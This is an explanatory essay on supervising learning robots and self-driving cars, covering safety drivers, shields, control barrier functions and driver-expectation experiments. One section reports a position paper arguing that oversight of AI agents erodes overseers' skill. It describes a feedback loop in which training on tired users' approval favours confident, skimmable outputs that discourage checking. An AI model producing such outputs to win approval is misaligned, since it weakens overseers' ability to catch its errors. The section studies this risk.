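Cameras can show when a driver looks away or seems sleepy. *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework* (2022) proposes combining such monitoring with measures to prevent fatigue and reduce its effects, but it does not test whether those measures prevent misses. Francesca Favaro, who led Waymo's safety research and best practices, told Axios (*Smart cars' biggest safety risk?*, 2022) that cameras help but are not enough. She also wanted frequent breaks, training in the signs of fatigue and regular self-assessments. Waymo also suggested small tasks during long quiet periods, such as pressing a button on the steering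 wheel.

Pressing a button shows that the driver is awake, but a driver can do it without following what the car is doing, much as Bainbridge's operators could fill in a log. Gaze has a similar weakness. In a Volvo test-track study, some drivers looked straight at an obstacle and still hit it.

A more direct check is to plant errors and see whether the supervisor catches them. Airports already do this by adding fake weapons to X-ray images of luggage, which also makes threats less rare for the screeners. Bainbridge opposed artificially raising a computer's failure rate because operators would stop trusting it, but some distrust of an exploring policy is useful. Planting a steering error on a public road would be dangerous, so teams would have to use a simulator or a closed track. The results with practice clips in Kosovicheva and colleagues' experiments suggest that an occasional session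 there would not keep drivers good at catching errors for long on the road.

Simulator training is also limited because trainers can rehearse only the faults they can imagine, and an exploring policy may produce others. Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies for unfamiliar faults, and found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticises treating variation in human performance as a liability to eliminate, and argues that few of the usual remedies, including training, procedures and automation, would work without that variation. A programme that made safety drivers perfectly predictable might lose the flexible judgement that supporters want from a human in the car.

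### Does overseeing wear down the overseer?

Bainbridge's argument now also comes up in debates about AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out multi-step tasks such as writing and running code. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing these agents damages the abilities that good oversight requires. Users face so many requests for approval that they stop reading them closely. They also do less of the work themselves, so they get less practice at weighing evidence and spotting mistakes, and gradually lose track of what the agent is doing.

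Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems using people's approval. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training may favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. These would make users less likely to check carefully.

This is a position paper with no new experiment, and some of its claims have much more evidence than others. Mitchell and colleagues cite an observational study of doctors at several medical centres who had used AI during colonoscopies as evidence for the loss of skill. The study provides evidence from professional work, but its observational design cannot easily rule out other causes. They also cite brain recordings showing weaker connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which falls well short of showing that those people would miss an agent's mistake.

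Research on experienced software developers is closer to a study of oversight itself. Developers supervising coding agents treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts are risky, but they don't show that the developers had lost skill. Some of the other evidence comes from personal accounts, including an anonymous Reddit post. Mitchell and colleagues call the feedback loop "potential" and offer no measurements of it. Much of their evidence concerns people who used AI to do their own work, so the stronger claim, that overseeing causes the decline, remains an inference.

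Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, regular work without AI and planted errors, much like the measures for safety drivers. Earlier research in other settings supports several of these measures, but the team did not test the full set on people overseeing agents.

A similar but simpler feedback loop arises when a car learns from its supervisor. The Twizy kept collecting reward until its driver took over, and Li and colleagues' policy learned about danger only when a human intervened. If a tired driver lets the car pass too close to a cyclist, the policy gets no sign that anything was wrong and may do it again. Neither trial measured how often this happened, but the way both policies learned makes it possible.

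## The case for a formal filter: shields and control barrier functions

Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response wherever a failure develops within a few seconds, and advocates of formal filters think this applies to exploring policies. Their filter is a program that checks every action against a model of the machine. It checks just as thoroughly after long use or a week without incident. It also responds within one control cycle, the interval at which a robot computes a new command, usually a small fraction of a second.

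The filter only has to check whether the command the neural network has just issued keeps the machine in the safe set, whereas a safety driver must guess what a half-trained network may do next. If an overnight update makes the policy worse, the filter intervenes more often, but its guarantee stays the same.

With a formal filter, safety also depends less on the length of the training run. A human supervisor's occasional misses add up over many dangerous actions, but a valid filter catches the hundredth as reliably as the first, as long as its model is accurate and includes the hazard.

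Such a guarantee excludes a specified class of failures while stated conditions hold, such as the weather, the type of road and the ways in which nearby vehicles may move. Hsu and colleagues therefore reject the objection that these guarantees aim at absolute safety, which nobody can achieve.

### The perfect filter

The argument rests on a short proposition by Hsu and colleagues. Let *x* be the state, *u* the action and *d* the disturbance, meaning whatever the model cannot predict, such as a gust of wind or wear in a motor. The model *f* gives the next state, *f*(*x*, *u*, *d*). Engineers set bounds on *d* and require safety for every value within them. Let Ω\* be the largest safe set, and let *U*ₛ(*x*) be all the actions that keep the next state inside Ω\* whatever the disturbance does. Then there is a filter φ, which takes the state and the proposed action and returns the action to carry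 out, with these properties:

- φ(*x*, *u*) is in *U*ₛ(*x*) whenever *U*ₛ(*x*) contains any action at all.
- φ(*x*, *u*) = *u* whenever *u* is already in *U*ₛ(*x*).
- A machine that starts in Ω\* never enters the failure set.

The filter replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves safe actions unchanged, which is enough to keep the machine safe forever. Every state in Ω\* has at least one safe action, so the filter can always return one.

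Under the same proposition, the best policy behind the filter performs as well as the best policy that obeys the safety rule on its own. One team can therefore build the filter without knowing the task, while another trains the policy purely for reward.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) extended this result to learning. The paper considers any algorithm that is guaranteed to converge on a standard learning problem with bounded rewards and unchanging dynamics. It proves that with a perfect filter in place, the algorithm still converges, the machine never leaves the safe set during training, and the final policy earns as much reward as the best safe policy. The algorithm needs no information about the filter. This answers the common complaint that safety must reduce performance, but only for the end of training, because the theorem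 does not bound how long learning takes. The theorem also assumes that a perfect filter is available and that every run starts inside Ω\*.

Engineers can compute a perfect filter for small systems by treating the disturbance as an opponent that tries to force a failure. Let *g*(*x*) be the margin to failure, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, with negative values inside the failure set. The value *V*(*x*) is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the controller and its opponent both play as well as possible:

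*V*(*x*) = min{ *g*(*x*), max over *u* of min over *d* of *V*(*f*(*x*, *u*, *d*)) }

Ω\* consists of the states where *V* is at least zero. A computer starts with *V* = *g* and applies the formula repeatedly until the values stop changing. It usually stores them on a grid, whose size grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 points for each variable, six variables need a trillion entries, and Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six continuous variables. Most robots have more, so working filters simplify the model, check fewer possible futures or use a smaller safe set.

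### Computing a shield

A shield uses a simplified model of the environment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) explains the method with a 100-litre hot-water tank. A learner opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to save energy. It has to experiment because nobody knows in advance how the energy needed for heating depends on the water level.

The engineers begin by writing the rule in temporal logic, a formal language with symbols for ideas such as "always" (G) and "at the next step" (X). The tank must never run dry or overflow. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds. For closing the valve, the second requirement reads:

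G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close)

That is, whenever the valve is open now and closed a second later, it stays closed for the two seconds after that.

They then build an abstract model, which needs only the facts relevant to the rule. Each second, between 0 and 1 litre flows out of the tank. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in if the valve is open, and none if it is closed. The model leaves out energy use because it doesn't affect whether the tank overflows.

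A program combines the rule and the model into a safety game with 602 states. On each turn, the environment picks any change in water level that the model permits, and the controller then sets the valve. The controller loses if the rule is ever broken. The program solves the game by working backwards from the losing states. It marks them, then marks every state from which the environment can force play into a marked state, and repeats this second step until it finds no more. The unmarked states, called the winning region, are the safe set of the abstract model.

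The finished shield allows an action only if it leads to the winning region whatever the environment does next. In the tank, it blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. An open valve must stay open for three seconds, which could add 6 litres if nobody draws any water, and 99 litres is the highest level the model treats as safe. Closing the valve for three seconds could lower the level by 3 litres, so the shield keeps it open until the level reaches 4 litres. Both limits follow from the rule and the flow rates, so nobody had to program them. The whole computation took less than a second.

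At 95 litres, opening the valve would look safe to an onlooker, and usually nothing would go wrong. The shield blocks the action anyway because it has to allow for the worst case. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the model would make a violation possible.

### Acting before or after the policy chooses

A shield can act before or after the policy chooses an action. A preemptive shield, or pre-shield, gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, much like Abel and colleagues' action pruning. A post-posed shield, or post-shield, lets the policy choose freely and replaces the choice if it is unsafe.

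Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) compare pre-shields and post-shields in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Pre-shields are simple to add to algorithms that accept a list of forbidden actions, and several popular algorithms have versions that do. Post-shields work with almost anything, including a finished policy that no longer learns.

But a post-shield complicates learning. Suppose the policy chooses to accelerate, the shield brakes instead, and the learner receives a reward. If the learner credits the reward to accelerating, it may keep choosing to accelerate, which is harmless only while the shield is there. If it is penalised for accelerating, it will tend to avoid accelerating, but the final policy isn't guaranteed to always do so. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield must stay on after training in both cases. Penalties can also make the learner worse at its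 task. In one of their grid-world tests, every penalised learner settled on an inferior route, and only a learner that submitted three ranked choices and received no penalty found the best one. Li and colleagues had a similar problem with human takeovers, where their simulated car learned not to move under a flat penalty.

Könighofer and colleagues recommend linking the reward to the action the machine actually carried out. They also suggest that a post-shield pick a substitute close to the policy's choice, to disturb exploration less.

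### Shields that accept some risk

A shield that plans for the worst case can block too many actions. A delivery drone cannot rule out a collision with another aircraft that behaves very erratically, so a shield with an absolute guarantee might leave it no safe action. Könighofer and colleagues describe an alternative that uses probabilities and tolerates a small risk.

Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of taking action *a* in state *s* as

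risk(*s*, *a*) = Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × *p*(*s*′)

The sum runs over all possible next states *s*′. P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the chance of reaching *s*′, and *p*(*s*′) is the chance of a violation within the chosen number of steps if the machine acts as safely as possible from then on. The shield allows an action if the action's risk is no higher than a threshold, for example 5 per cent over 15 steps. If every action's risk exceeds the threshold, the shield allows only the least risky ones.

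A probabilistic shield applies its threshold afresh at each step, so it doesn't cap the risk of a whole training run, which may contain millions of steps. Könighofer and colleagues describe a machine that can take either a safe action or one that fails 10 per cent of the time, and a shield that limits the risk of failure to 10 per cent over four steps. The shield allows the risky action on the first step because the machine could take only safe actions afterwards, and allows it on each later step for the same reason. A policy that takes the risky action all four times fails about 34 per cent of the time. A shield could count the risks already taken, but such shields are harder to compute and tend to be conservative.

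Könighofer and colleagues demonstrate both types with a simulated drone that delivers packages on a grid. In one demonstration, they modelled a second drone as if it were trying to cause a collision. The shielded learner never collided and learned the delivery in a fraction of the time taken by the unshielded one, which eventually did about as well, but only after many violations.

The other demonstration added wind, which had a 5 per cent chance of pushing the drone off course at each step. A shield with a threshold of zero forced the drone to take a long detour around the buildings, which lowered the final reward. With thresholds of 3 and 5 per cent, the drone could fly between the buildings at a slightly greater distance from the walls. It learned faster and earned more reward than with no shield or a zero threshold, but it committed some violations during training.

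Shields still require someone to build a model of the environment. The best current methods handle billions of states, but realistic tasks may need far more. Pranger and Könighofer's software removes much of the programming work by connecting shield computation to a standard reinforcement learning toolkit, but they name the environment model as the main thing users still have to supply.

### Checking the next few seconds by simulation

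Model predictive shielding avoids computing the whole safe set in advance. In the basic version that Hsu and colleagues describe, the filter runs a short simulation in every control cycle, using the proposed action for the first step and the fallback, such as full braking, for the rest. The filter passes the action if the simulated machine reaches a state known to be safe, such as standing still where nothing else moves, without entering the failure set on the way. Otherwise it applies the fallback. In the model, the fallback always works because the filter passed the previous action only after checking that the fallback would succeed from the resulting state.

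Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle 30 metres ahead. It can brake at 6 metres per second squared and must stop at least 2 metres short. The filter runs every tenth of a second, and the policy proposes accelerating at 3 metres per second squared. During that tenth of a second the car would cover 1.5 metres and reach 15.3 metres per second, and it would then need another 19.5 metres to stop. The total of 21 metres is less than the 28 available, so the filter allows the action. If the obstacle were 21 metres away, only 19 metres would be available, so the filter would brake at once and the car would stop after 18.75 metres.

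A human driver who noticed the danger only at 30 metres and took one second to start braking would travel 15 metres in that second. The car would then reach the obstacle at about 24 km/h.

When the model is uncertain, the program simulates every future that the bounds on the disturbance allow, and all of them must end safely. The fallback needs no proof because the simulation checks it before each use, so it can be a neural network trained by trial and error. A poor fallback makes the filter more cautious but not less safe.

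The main drawback is that the filter intervenes abruptly. The car in the example may accelerate towards the obstacle until the last safe moment and then brake as hard as it can. If the policy repeatedly chooses actions that would cross the limit, the filter can also switch on and off rapidly, which control engineers call chattering.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function makes the intervention gradual. It is a function *h* of the state that is non-negative inside a safe set. The filter limits how fast *h* may fall:

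ḣ(*x*, *u*) ≥ −α *h*(*x*)

Here ḣ is the rate at which *h* changes when the machine takes action *u*, and α is a positive number that the engineers choose. (The general theory also allows a suitable increasing function of *h* in place of α*h*.) The condition lets *h* fall quickly far from the edge of the safe set, where *h* is large, but not at all at the edge, where *h* is zero. If a policy always makes *h* fall as fast as the condition allows, *h* shrinks as *h*(0)e^(−αt), which approaches zero without reaching it.

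For *h* to qualify as a control barrier function, some available action must satisfy the inequality in every state of the safe set. The filter then looks for the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposed:

minimise ½‖*u* − *u*(policy)‖² subject to ḣ(*x*, *u*) ≥ −α *h*(*x*)

For many machines, ḣ depends linearly on the action. The problem is then a quadratic program, which minimises a squared quantity under linear limits, and a computer can solve it at each control cycle. If the policy's action already satisfies the inequality, the solution is that action.

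For the car, a natural choice of *h* is the distance left over after braking to a stop. With distance *d*, speed *v*, maximum braking of 6 metres per second squared and a margin of 2 metres,

*h* = *d* − *v*²/12 − 2

At 30 metres and 15 metres per second, *h* = 30 − 18.75 − 2 = 9.25 metres. Two things change *h* from moment to moment. The distance shrinks at speed *v*, and the braking distance grows when the car accelerates. If *a* is the acceleration, ḣ = −*v* − *va*/6. Putting this into the inequality and solving for *a* gives

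*a* ≤ 6(α*h*/*v* − 1)

With α = 1 the limit is −2.3 metres per second squared, so the car must already brake gently. With α = 2 the limit is +1.4, so the car may still speed up a little. If the policy proposes accelerating at 3, as before, the filter changes the command to −2.3 with α = 1 and to +1.4 with α = 2. If the policy proposes braking at 4, the filter doesn't change the command at either setting.

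α therefore sets how early the filter steps in. A low value gives a smooth ride but blocks many harmless actions, so the policy learns less about what happens near the obstacle. A high value leaves more freedom and postpones the braking until it has to be hard. At α = 5 the limit would be +12.5, more than an ordinary car can manage, so the filter would not yet restrict the car at all. At the edge of the safe set, where *h* = 0, the limit is −6 for every α, which is exactly the full braking the car can deliver.

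α cannot be arbitrarily high, because a computer issues commands at intervals. Hsu and colleagues' proof requires α multiplied by the length of the control cycle to be less than 1. A filter that runs ten times a second would need α below 10. Practical filters often add a small extra margin for what happens between commands.

Finding *h* is the difficult part. The distance to the obstacle minus the 2-metre margin doesn't work, because its rate of change is −*v*, which doesn't depend on the acceleration, so braking has no immediate effect on it. At 12 metres from the obstacle and 15 metres per second, with α = 1, the inequality becomes −15 ≥ −10, which no command can satisfy. The *v*²/12 term solves this problem for a car on a straight road with good grip. For a walking robot or a car among other moving vehicles, the right formula is much harder to find. Hsu and colleagues note that existing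 methods tend to work only for restricted classes of machine and scale badly.

### What learners do behind a filter

*End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) is an early demonstration of learning with a barrier function as the safety filter. In one simulation, the learner had to balance a pendulum without letting it tilt more than one radian, about 57 degrees. The filter began with a model in which the pendulum's mass and length were both 40 per cent too high. As data came in, a statistical method estimated the model's error and a confidence range, and the filter planned for the unfavourable end of that range, so safety was guaranteed only with high probability. The filtered pendulum stayed within its limits throughout, while unfiltered learners severely exceeded them.

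In the other simulation, the learner drove the fourth car in a line of five and tried to save fuel in congested traffic. The filter enforced a gap of 2 metres. Almost all trials without the filter had collisions, even late in training, but none with it did, even though the model of the other drivers was inaccurate.

Cheng and colleagues tested two learning algorithms on this task. One never found a good policy, but its filtered version still kept a safe distance throughout. This result is their best support for the claim that the guarantee doesn't depend on how well the policy learns. A human supervisor would have had to stay alert for that entire unsuccessful training run.

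Oh and colleagues tested their theorem on a simulated robot car with two tasks. In one, the car drove to a goal past four pillars inside a square wall. In the other, it earned reward for circling quickly without crossing the wall. They compared two filters with two unfiltered methods, a standard learner whose run ended at each violation and a method that limits the expected amount of unsafe behaviour. One filter simulated the fallback before each action, as in model predictive shielding, and had no violations in five repetitions of either task. The other used a neural network's estimate of whether a state was safe, and allowed some violations, though fewer than either unfiltered method.

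The table compares filtered learners with unfiltered ones in these and similar experiments.

| Source | Simulated task | Violations without a filter | Violations with a filter | Performance with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alshiekh and colleagues | Driving round a block | Still crashing at the end of training | None | Learned faster |
| Könighofer and colleagues | Delivering a package near a hostile drone | Many before it learned to avoid the drone | None | Similar in the end, reached much sooner |
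| Cheng and colleagues | Following cars in congestion | Collisions in almost all trials | None | Better |
| Oh and colleagues | Driving to a goal past pillars | Repeated during training | None with simulation checks | About equal |
| Oh and colleagues | Circling quickly inside a wall | More than with any other method | None with simulation checks | Better |

The zero violation counts are impressive, but they mostly confirm the mathematics. A filter with a valid model should allow no violations, and in a simulator the filter's model can match the world exactly or nearly so. Cheng and colleagues used faulty models, which made their test harder.

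The improvement in the performance column is more surprising, because people often expect a filter to hold a learner back. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter helped in the circling task because the fastest driving is close to the wall. An unfiltered learner wastes many runs crashing there, while a filtered one gets more experience of useful driving. In the goal task, where the car could often avoid the obstacles without help, the filter made little difference to the speed of learning. Könighofer and colleagues warn that a strict shield may also keep the learner from discovering the best policy, and that some experience of unsafe states can help it understand its task.

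Penalties alone are a poor substitute for a filter. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared the two on the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. After training, the unfiltered policy spent 23 per cent of its time steps outside the safe set, and the filtered policy spent none. Their returns were almost identical, at 88.5 and 88.6. A third policy, which learned from penalties for violations, was outside the safe set for about 22 per cent of steps, and its average return fell to 54.4. Each figure comes from only three repetitions, but the gap in violations is far larger than the variation between repetitions.

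Filters for complicated robots often involve learning. Oh and colleagues trained their fallback in a simulator, where failures do no harm. *FAITH* (2026) also uses a learned filter, for systems with too many variables for exact computation. In one test, the unfiltered policy had a safety rate of only 21.5 per cent. In another, a policy trained with a fixed copy of the learned filter reached 100 per cent. The policy earned less reward when it had not trained with the filter's corrections, because it had not adapted to them. Oh and colleagues also recommend using the same filter in training and afterwards.

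In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) remove the filter after training. They trained a humanoid robot in simulation with a barrier function that corrected its commands and a reward that favoured commands needing no correction. The filter used a simplified model with a few key quantities, such as the position of the robot's centre of mass. The real robot then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter, so it needed less computing power and did not have to rely on noisy estimates of its state. But the barrier function no longer checks each command, so the robot's safety depends on how well the policy has learned.

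## Whether a supervisor can foresee what an exploring policy will do

A safety driver sees an action only once the car has begun to carry it out, so the driver has to predict the policy as well as the traffic. Some human supervisors have an easier task because they see the action the policy proposes and can replace it before it is carried out.

### Seeing the action or only its effects

A supervisor who can't see a proposed action must predict it as well as judge where it would lead, and an unexpected action uses up part of the time left to correct it. A car travelling at 50 km/h that turns five degrees towards a kerb one metre away reaches it in about 0.8 seconds, which is very little time for a driver who didn't expect the turn. At 10 km/h the car takes about four seconds, so the Twizy's driver could manage with much less foresight.

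Showing every action to a person is slow. A policy that issues ten commands a second issues 36,000 an hour, and a person who spent one second on each would need ten hours to check them. Slowing the task down, as Saunders and colleagues did with their games, works in simple cases, but a moving car can't wait for each check. According to *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2020), this approach also scales badly to complex tasks because people have to intervene so much.

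In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) argue that supervisors normally bear a heavy mental burden because they have to predict a car's path themselves throughout training. They tried a program that draws the path the car would follow over the next second if it kept repeating its current action. The path is green if it is safe and red if it leads to a collision, and the person can take over before the car gets there. They tested this in MetaDrive, the simulator Li and colleagues had used for HACO.

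During 10,000 steps of training, which took about 12 minutes, the person drove 29 per cent of the time. The trained policy then succeeded on 76 per cent of test drives. With HACO and the same number of steps, the person drove 63 per cent of the time and the policy succeeded on 11 per cent. But Cai and colleagues also changed how the policy learned from each takeover, so this comparison doesn't show how much the display helped. They tested the parts of their method separately, but with a program in place of the human, so those tests can't show whether people foresee more with the display.

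Other methods use a program to predict trouble and call a person. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robot policies, describes one such method, ThriftyDAgger, which requests help when a situation is unfamiliar or likely to end in failure, up to a limit on total human help. *AutoIntervene* (2026) applies a similar idea to robots that plan a short sequence of movements at a time. A program scores each planned sequence together with the camera view, hands control to the operator if the scores fail a calibrated test, and returns control once the robot's plans pass again. In both methods, the program rather than the operator has to foresee the error, early enough for a person to act. Peng and colleagues wanted to avoid this reliance on automatic requests for help.

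### Unpredictable commands, predictable paths

The Twizy's driver had no such display. The random noise in the car's commands followed a standard formula called an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. At each step the noise *x* changes as follows:

*x*(next) = *x* + θ(μ − *x*) + σε

Here μ is the value the noise drifts back towards, and θ sets how strongly it does so. The term ε is a fresh random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and σ sets the size of these random kicks. In their simulator, Kendall and colleagues got the best results with θ = 0.6 and σ = 0.4, on a steering scale from −1 to 1. If the noise centres on zero, the formula becomes

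*x*(next) = 0.4*x* + 0.4ε

Each value therefore keeps 40 per cent of the previous one and adds a new kick. The variance *V*, the average squared size of the noise, settles at about 0.19, the solution of *V* = 0.16*V* + 0.16. Its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.44, almost half the distance from straight ahead to the steering limit.

The correlation between two values of the noise is 0.4 when they are one step apart, 0.16 at two steps, and 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.0001, at ten. The Twizy's policy issued ten commands a second, so after one second the noise was practically uncorrelated with its earlier value.

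Nobody could predict single commands under these conditions. Even a supervisor who knew the current noise exactly could narrow the likely range of the next value by only about 8 per cent. The car's path is much easier to predict, because it depends on the steering over many steps, and leftward and rightward noise largely cancel. Averaged over one second, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.20. The weight of the car and the limited speed of its steering motor probably smooth the path further.

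Kendall and colleagues found that noise was easier to anticipate when it returned quickly to zero, even though this made consecutive commands less alike. Drivers therefore probably anticipate the car's path rather than each command. The table compares the simulator values with two invented alternatives that make the noise return to zero more slowly.

| Noise | θ | σ | Standard deviation of one command | Correlation after one step | Correlation after ten steps | Standard deviation of one-second average |
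|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator values | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.4 | 0.0001 | 0.20 |
| Slower, same size | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Slower and larger | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.78 |

Slower noise makes the next command easier to guess but pushes the car further off course. In the last row, the average push over one second is about four times as large as with the simulator values, although the steering limits would cut off some of it. Such noise exposes the policy to more varied situations, which helps it learn. But the driver sees a swerve lasting a second or more and can't tell whether it is noise that will soon fade or a real steering error.

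Even with quick, gentle noise, small deviations add up unless something corrects them, so the car needed frequent takeovers when random commands alone steered it. A policy that has learned to follow the lane can correct its course ten times a second, so its path becomes more predictable as training goes on. Kendall and colleagues' settings halved the noise every 250 runs, so it fell by only about 3 per cent over the 11 runs the better learner needed on the Twizy. These figures are approximate for the real car, because the engineers adjusted the noise until the car moved much as it had in the simulator.

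A forecast like Cai and colleagues' would work badly with this kind of noise, because it assumes that the current action continues for a second. With the simulator values, the average noise over that second would typically be only about a sixth of its current value, so the display would show many swerves that the car would never make. Since a computer generates the noise, engineers could generate it a second in advance and include it in the forecast. The driver could then anticipate deliberate exploration, but not mistakes in the policy itself.

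### A policy that changes between runs

A driver can also learn a policy's habits, such as cutting a particular bend, but training changes them. The Twizy's network stayed the same during a run, and the computer usually made 250 adjustments to it between runs, so what the driver learned in one run might not apply to the next.

Small adjustments to a learned policy can change its behaviour more than practitioners expect. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, studied programs learning to play Atari games. In a typical program, a single adjustment changed which action the program rated best in about 10 per cent of situations. When they asked more than 50 practitioners how many adjustments such a change would take, the median answer was 1,000. The changes continued after the programs had stopped improving. In Pong, where the policy was arguably perfect, each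 adjustment still changed the preferred action in about 5 per cent of situations.

The 10 per cent figure doesn't transfer directly to a car. The Atari programs chose from at most 18 actions, so a tiny change in their estimates could switch the choice. The Twizy's network produced a steering angle, which can shift by a small and harmless amount. But *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes the same kind of unexpected change in networks that, like the Twizy's, output actions directly. Each training adjustment can change the network's output in situations that were not in the batch of data used for that adjustment. A driver who saw the car handle a bend well in one run therefore can't assume it will do so in the next.

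Turning off the noise wouldn't make a learning policy fully predictable either, because learning keeps changing how it acts. Schaul and colleagues found that these changes alone often produced enough exploration for their programs to learn well. They also tested a program that acted on an older copy of its network while the latest version kept learning. Replacing the copy about every 1,000 adjustments to the network preserved most of the benefit for exploration, although some games needed more frequent replacement. If the same held for cars, a team training at the Twizy's rate could give the driver about four runs to get used to each version.

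Professional safety drivers face a slower version of the same problem. In *Work with AI and Work for AI*, Chu, Zong and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 drivers from eight Chinese companies who supervised highly automated cars on city streets. After each software or hardware change, the drivers had to relearn how the car behaved. Engineers usually told them only roughly what had changed, so they had to find out in traffic. One driver needed about a year to get to know the car well enough to predict it better, whereas the supervisor of a policy that changes after every run has only minutes to learn each version.

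Ordinary job descriptions for safety drivers also fit exploration poorly. BSI's *Safety driver* (2023), a definition from the British standards body, includes "detecting deviations from expected behaviour" among the driver's tasks. An exploring policy deviates by design, so the driver has to judge which deviations are dangerous, and knowing how the car normally behaves is of limited help. Learning methods built around human takeovers sometimes assume that supervisors can predict the policy. *MILE* (2025), one such method for robots, lists among its limitations the assumption that people have an accurate mental model of the robot's policy.

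### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

Even a driver who sees a danger may wrongly expect the car to deal with it. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) studied this in three experiments on a Swedish test track with 106 Volvo employees, none of whom worked as test drivers or developed automated driving. Each supervised a car that steered itself and followed another car at up to 70 km/h. After about 30 minutes of highly reliable driving, the car in front swerved out of the lane and revealed an obstacle about three seconds ahead, either a full rubbish bag or an inflatable car.

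| Experiment | Drivers | Preparation | Car's response to the obstacle | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | Brief instructions to supervise | Braked automatically | 6 steered away, only 1 of them before the car braked |
| 2 | 16 | Written manual and reminders to watch the road | None | 5 crashed |
| 3 | 60 | Classroom training on the car's limits and reminders to watch the road; half also had to hold the wheel | None | 16 crashed |

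In the first experiment, more than a third of the drivers looked away from the road for over eight seconds at least once, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. In the second experiment, drivers received reminders and none looked away for that long. But 21 of the 76 drivers (28 per cent) in the second and third experiments still crashed while looking at the obstacle. The crash rate was 31 per cent among those who had read the manual and 27 per cent among those with classroom training, so more detailed instruction made little visible difference. One driver who hit the bag had been about to steer but held back because "I thought the car would steer away from the bag."

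Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, re-examined the recordings of those 76 drivers to see when each one reacted. They grouped the drivers by how much they had trusted the car to handle the obstacle, with 46 in the high-trust group, 26 in the low-trust group and four in between. All 21 crashes occurred in the high-trust group.

Drivers with low trust and drivers with high trust both glimpsed the obstacle early from a bend, before the car in front hid it again. Both groups typically showed surprise roughly seven and a half seconds before reaching it. But the low-trust drivers typically began to steer 1.9 seconds before the obstacle, and the high-trust drivers only 1.1 seconds before it. Since both groups noticed the obstacle equally early, the difference seems to lie in what they expected the car to do. About 95 per cent of those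 who crashed said they had expected the car to act, although the researchers had told them about its limits. About a third of them never touched the wheel. In the third experiment, drivers who had to hold the wheel steered no earlier than the others.

Trust may not have been the cause, for two reasons. First, the drivers rated their trust after the event, so a driver who had just hit the obstacle might have reported high trust to explain doing nothing, and one who had just avoided it might have reported low trust because the car failed. Second, drivers who crashed also differed in attention from those who did not. Tivesten, Victor and Gustavsson found in *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* that crashing was associated with looking at the road less, staring fixedly at its centre and responding slowly to reminders before the obstacle appeared. According to Pipkorn and colleagues, 70 per cent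 of those who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road during the preceding half hour. A driver can look at the obstacle in the last seconds and still have a poor idea of what the car has been doing.

In an American experiment, Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021), in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, trained 96 people to expect either a more or a less capable steering system, regardless of what the car could do. Later, on a test track, the car either drifted out of its lane without warning or came up without warning behind a slow vehicle that had suddenly been revealed. Drivers trained to expect a more capable system were more likely to have their hands off the wheel just beforehand. But the training had no clear effect on how quickly the event was over, and 13 of the 96 had not reacted after six seconds, when the experimenter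 stepped in.

This result is evidence that wrong expectations don't always delay the driver, but it is weaker than it looks because Russell and colleagues timed the end of each event, and some drivers let cruise control slow the car behind the slow vehicle. Half an hour of watching a car perform well may also shape expectations more than training before a drive does.

Newer work also suggests that people anticipate less when they aren't driving. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, most drivers responded to hazards proactively when they drove manually. When they supervised a self-steering car with their hands off the wheel, they acted later and closer to a collision. Wrong expectations can also affect people who drive themselves. In *Prepared for the expected but unready for the unexpected* (Massironi, Petilli and colleagues, 2025), drivers in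 a virtual simulation braked more slowly when their expectations about distractions were wrong, although they kept their lane more precisely.

*Drivers use active gaze to monitor waypoints during automated driving* may explain part of the difficulty. People who steer know what they are about to do with the wheel, which helps them predict the car's path. Drivers in the study lost that signal when the car steered itself, and they looked further ahead, perhaps to make up for the added uncertainty. If so, a safety driver loses a useful source of foresight even before the policy adds any noise.

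### Do trained safety drivers expect more?

The Volvo drivers had watched a car work well for half an hour, while a safety driver supervising a new policy sees it fail repeatedly and has little reason to trust it. A crash caused by misplaced trust is therefore less likely early in training. But once the policy improves, the supervisor may have watched it drive without error for longer than the Volvo drivers did.

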